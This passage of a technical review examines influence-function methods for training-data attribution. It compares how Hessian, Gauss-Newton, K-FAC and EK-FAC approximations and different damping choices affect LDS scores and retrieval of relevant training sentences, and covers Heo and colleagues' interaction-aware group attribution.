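To measure the error in each approximate matrix Ĥ, they applied its inverse to a training gradient v, multiplied the result by the true Hessian, and checked how close this came to v:

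curvature error = average of ‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖²/‖v‖²

The table gives each step's share of the total increase in this error between the Hessian and K-FAC, followed by its share of the total loss in LDS:

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to G | 3.5%, 72% | 2.6%, 19% | 0.04%, 5% |
| G to diagonal blocks | 6.7%, 13% | 12.6%, 26% | 8.3%, 47% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6%, −2% | 26.8%, 30% | 50.7%, 9% |
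| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2%, 18% | 58.1%, 24% | 41.0%, 39% |

After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G caused only 3.5% of the curvature error but 72% of the loss in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, it caused 5% of the loss in LDS. The −2% means EK-FAC did slightly better than the diagonal blocks at 10 epochs.

These percentages are shares of the total fall in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC, although Hong and colleagues at one point describe the 72% as a drop in percentage points. If the LDS fell by 0.1 in total, the first step would account for about 0.07. The total also differs between columns. The five methods had similar scores after 1,000 epochs, so the 47% for the block-diagonal step may be a small loss.

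The shares are also imprecise. In a network with one hidden layer, the block-diagonal step accounted for 9% of the LDS loss with 16 units per layer and 47% with 32, although Hong and colleagues found that width generally had little effect. They warn that their scores are least certain early in training and in deep networks, and the 72% came from a deep network early in training.

In their abstract, they attribute most of the curvature error and the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's eigenvalues. In their tables, using those eigenvalues usually causes the largest share of the curvature error, but never more than 46% of the loss in LDS.

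### Why a small curvature error can do more harm

The four-parameter example, with eigenvalues of 100, 1, 0.01 and −0.005, shows how the two shares can differ so much. The table gives the effect of two changes to the inverse, again with a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1) and no damping:

| Change | Curvature error | Example's score on itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −99 |
| Drop the fourth direction | 0.25 | 101 |
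| Use 20 instead of 100 for the first eigenvalue | 4 | −99 |

Dropping the fourth direction reverses the sign of the score but adds little to the curvature error. Underestimating the steepest curvature by a factor of five adds 16 times as much error but leaves the score almost unchanged. The error measure multiplies by the Hessian, which shrinks mistakes in flat directions, but influence estimates are most sensitive to mistakes in those directions. A low curvature error therefore doesn't show that a matrix is suitable for influence estimates.

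Zhu and Cangelosi judge EK-FAC by a different error bound, which depends only on its eigenvalues because they assume that its eigenvectors are correct. If the eigenvectors were correct, the corrected eigenvalues would be too, apart from sampling error, and the bound would be close to zero. The rest of EK-FAC's error comes from its incorrect eigenvectors. Hong and colleagues compared these eigenvectors with those of the exact blocks, and the match got worse with depth. They checked only the 20% of directions with the highest curvature, so the match in flat directions is unknown.

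### Dropping negative curvature after ten epochs

The exact Hessian did surprisingly well after only 10 epochs. Its pseudo-inverse kept every negative eigenvalue with magnitude above 0.0001, and each of these reverses the sign of its contribution. Unrolled differentiation gives a positive response in such directions, so the reversed signs should make the estimates worse.

One possible explanation is that switching to G also removes useful positive curvature. In the two-weight ReLU network, the Hessian's eigenvalues were 2 + e and −e, where e is the output minus the target. If the output is 0.05 too low, the second eigenvalue is 0.05. The inverse Hessian then multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by 20, while the pseudo-inverse of G drops it because G's eigenvalue there is zero. Output errors are large early in training and shrink later, which fits the fall from 72% to 5%.

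The lack of damping may also have put G at a disadvantage. An eigenvalue of 0.0002 in G is above the cutoff, and its inverse is 5,000. If the network's curvature adds 0.01 in that direction, the Hessian's inverse there is about 98. Adding damping of 0.01 to G would reduce its inverse to the same value.

The length of training suggests that much more damping was appropriate. Ten epochs took about 500 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.03 and followed a cosine schedule. If the rate fell to zero, SOURCE's formula of 1/(ηK) gives λ of about 0.13, more than a thousand times the cutoff. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the pseudo-inverse multiplies the gradient by 1,000, but 500 steps of training would move the parameters by only about 8 times the gradient. For 1,000 epochs, the formula gives about 0.0013, much closer to the cutoff.

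Hong and colleagues left out damping because they thought it would affect the five matrices differently and make the comparison unfair. A cutoff also affects them differently. In the earlier example with tilted eigenvectors, the true eigenvalues were 100 and 0, and EK-FAC's were 99.99 and 0.01. A cutoff of 0.0001 removes the flat direction from the exact inverse, but EK-FAC keeps it and multiplies its gradient component by 100. This difference could cause some of the loss in LDS attributed to EK-FAC.

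They tested only one cutoff and no damping, and they suggest filling both gaps by testing cutoffs from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01 and damping from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1. The 72% is a reason to doubt that better solvers for G are enough when training stops very early. ASTRA, for example, converges to the solution for damped G, so it cannot recover anything lost by replacing the Hessian with G. But the 72% is not a good reason to invert an indefinite Hessian until someone tests those cutoffs and damping values.

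### Language models trained without the relevant sentences

Retraining a language model 5,000 times is impractical, so Sindlinger and colleagues trained only two models for each property they studied, such as a grammatical construction. They trained one on the full corpus and the other on the corpus without the sentences that contained the property. They then kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence scores for these items ranked the removed sentences highly.

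The largest training set, for a GPT-2-type model with 356 million parameters, had 5.6 billion tokens. Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". Sindlinger and colleagues scored each of 5 million training sentences by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one.

The study compared three ways of handling curvature: GradSim, which ignores it and takes the cosine between gradients; K-FAC, used for the main comparison; and EK-FAC, used only in a supplementary test.

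The third method, TrackStar, came from Chang and colleagues in 2025. As Sindlinger and colleagues implemented it, it works as follows:

1. Compress the gradient for each weight matrix to 64 × 64 numbers with random projections.
2. For each weight matrix, average the products of these numbers over the training sentences, and separately over the test sentences. This gives two matrices that serve as rough substitutes for the Hessian.
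3. Mix the two matrices, giving the second enough weight to suppress the 1,000 directions that most dominate the test gradients.
4. Multiply each gradient by the inverse square root of the mixture and take the cosine between the results.

TrackStar computes gradients on the actual next words, so its matrix is an empirical Fisher matrix. All three methods in the comparison used compressed gradients and cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length. Their scores can therefore rank examples but cannot predict how much the loss would change.

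The table gives the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that came from the removed set, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Construction | Test items | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items ("anymore") | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There are" with a quantifier | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
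| Wh-islands ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC beat GradSim by 9 to 18 percentage points, so some correction for curvature helped. TrackStar did much worse than GradSim on wh-islands, although Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest. This may be because TrackStar suppresses directions that the test sentences share. If all of them contain the same construction, those directions may include the construction itself.

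TrackStar did best on facts, such as which city is the capital of a country, with K-FAC close behind. But the best result was only 35% for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. Of the sentences K-FAC ranked in its top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two names in the fact and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a finite verb made up 22%, and most of them also mentioned a correct name, so these groups overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the use of cosines, which gives a single name in a very short sentence more weight.

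They conclude that influence functions find relevant training examples overall, and that K-FAC is the most consistent of the three methods. Many high-ranked sentences outside the removed set were also relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The percentages may therefore understate how good the rankings are.

Other features of the test add noise. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single seed, and the two models saw their data in different orders, so some answers probably changed by chance. For reflexives, 354 answers were right only after training on the full corpus, but 103 were right only after training without the relevant sentences. A hand check found that only 62% of the sentences selected by the wh-island filter contained the construction.

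Plain keyword search also found the removed sentences for reflexives every time, as expected, because the filter itself searched for those words. It did as well as K-FAC on wh-islands and worse in the other cases.

### More exact curvature made little difference to retrieval

In the supplementary test, with 500,000 sentences per construction, K-FAC did almost as well as EK-FAC. Sindlinger and colleagues set λ to a multiple of the average eigenvalue. The table gives the average percentage over the four constructions:

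| Method | λ = 0.01 × average | λ = 0.1 × average |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 55.4 | 56.1 |
| K-FAC | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| K-FAC, faster version | 52.7 | 54.1 |

The faster version, used for the main results, compresses the gradient and corrects for curvature in one operation. It has to damp K-FAC's two factors separately. This shortcut lost more accuracy than leaving out EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues, an omission that made a difference of less than half a point.

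In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the same change from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused between 18% and 46% of the loss in LDS. The two results are compatible because Sindlinger and colleagues used damping, which limits the effect of wrong eigenvalues in flat directions, and looked only at the ten highest-ranked sentences. The LDS, by contrast, depends on the sum of many scores, including small ones. Finding a few relevant documents may therefore not require as exact an inverse as predicting the result of retraining.

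### How recent papers choose damping

Methods for choosing λ still differ widely:

| Work | λ | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues' 2023 language-model study | A tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue | Scale of the curvature |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | A tenth of each K-FAC factor's average eigenvalue | Scale of the curvature |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.0009 to 0.10 | Length of training, 1/(ηK) |

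A λ based on the average eigenvalue adjusts to the scale of the loss, but it doesn't reflect how long the network trained. The formula 1/(ηK) accounts for training length but requires the learning rates from the original run. *Steering by Influence* uses a separate λ for each weight matrix, which allows for differences in scale between layers.

Other papers use a fixed number. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, used λ = 0.01 to predict the effect of removing groups of training examples, and λ = 0.5 to choose training data for small networks. They refer readers to an appendix for how they selected λ, but the appendix lists only these two values. It doesn't describe a selection procedure or give a value for their experiments on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

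The first value, λ = 0.01, happens to equal the weight-decay coefficient used to train those networks. With standard SGD, weight decay adds 0.01 to every eigenvalue of the training objective's Hessian. If G leaves out the penalty, G + 0.01I is therefore the correct Gauss-Newton matrix for that objective, with no extra damping. The second value, λ = 0.5, is harder to justify because the coefficient there was 0.03, and λ is about 17 times what the penalty would add.

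Heo and colleagues published a damping sweep for the first task, with λ between 0.005 and 0.1, on two-layer networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The rank correlation between estimated and actual group effects changed somewhat for ordinary influence functions and hardly at all for their method. This is reassuring for similar networks, but the range covers only a factor of 20. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS in one test, and a sweep that starts at 0.005 would miss most of that change.

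Damping may have had little effect in Sindlinger and colleagues' test because they chose λ relative to the average eigenvalue. Suppose a weight matrix has a million eigenvalues and the i-th largest is proportional to 1/i, like the tail that Meterez and colleagues measured. Lowering λ from a tenth of the average eigenvalue to a hundredth then only about doubles the component in the flattest direction. The exact multiple could therefore matter less, at least for spectra of this shape.

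### When the inverse is not the main source of error

Heo and colleagues' own method keeps the same inverse and changes how it is used. For a group of examples, the standard estimate adds up their individual effects on the parameters and assumes that the test loss is linear along the resulting change δ. They also include the curvature of the test loss:

change in test loss ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_tδ

Here g and H_t are the gradient and Hessian of the test loss. The second term contains a product for every pair of examples in the group, so it can account for similar examples moving the parameters in the same direction.

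In the earlier task of fitting one number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the minimum is at θ = 4. If the test target is also 4, the test gradient is zero, so the standard formula predicts that removing the 10 won't change the test loss, however accurate the inverse. The estimated change in θ is −1.5, and including the curvature of the test loss gives an estimated increase in that loss of 1.125. The actual increase is 2.

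Heo and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9. They removed groups of similar examples, usually 400 at a time, and retrained from scratch. The extra term improved the rank correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. Groups of similar examples are especially hard for the standard formula, so the gain would probably be smaller for random groups.

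They also used influence scores to choose 5% of a set of 270,000 instructions for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained on randomly chosen instructions averaged 63.0 over seven tasks, compared with 57.3 for the standard influence method and 66.9 for the version with the extra term. Both influence methods used the same compressed gradients, and the extra term added only about 50 seconds per task. The term lowers the value of instructions similar to those already chosen, which makes the selection more varied. The standard method scores each instruction as if the others were absent, and a more exact inverse would not have corrected this.
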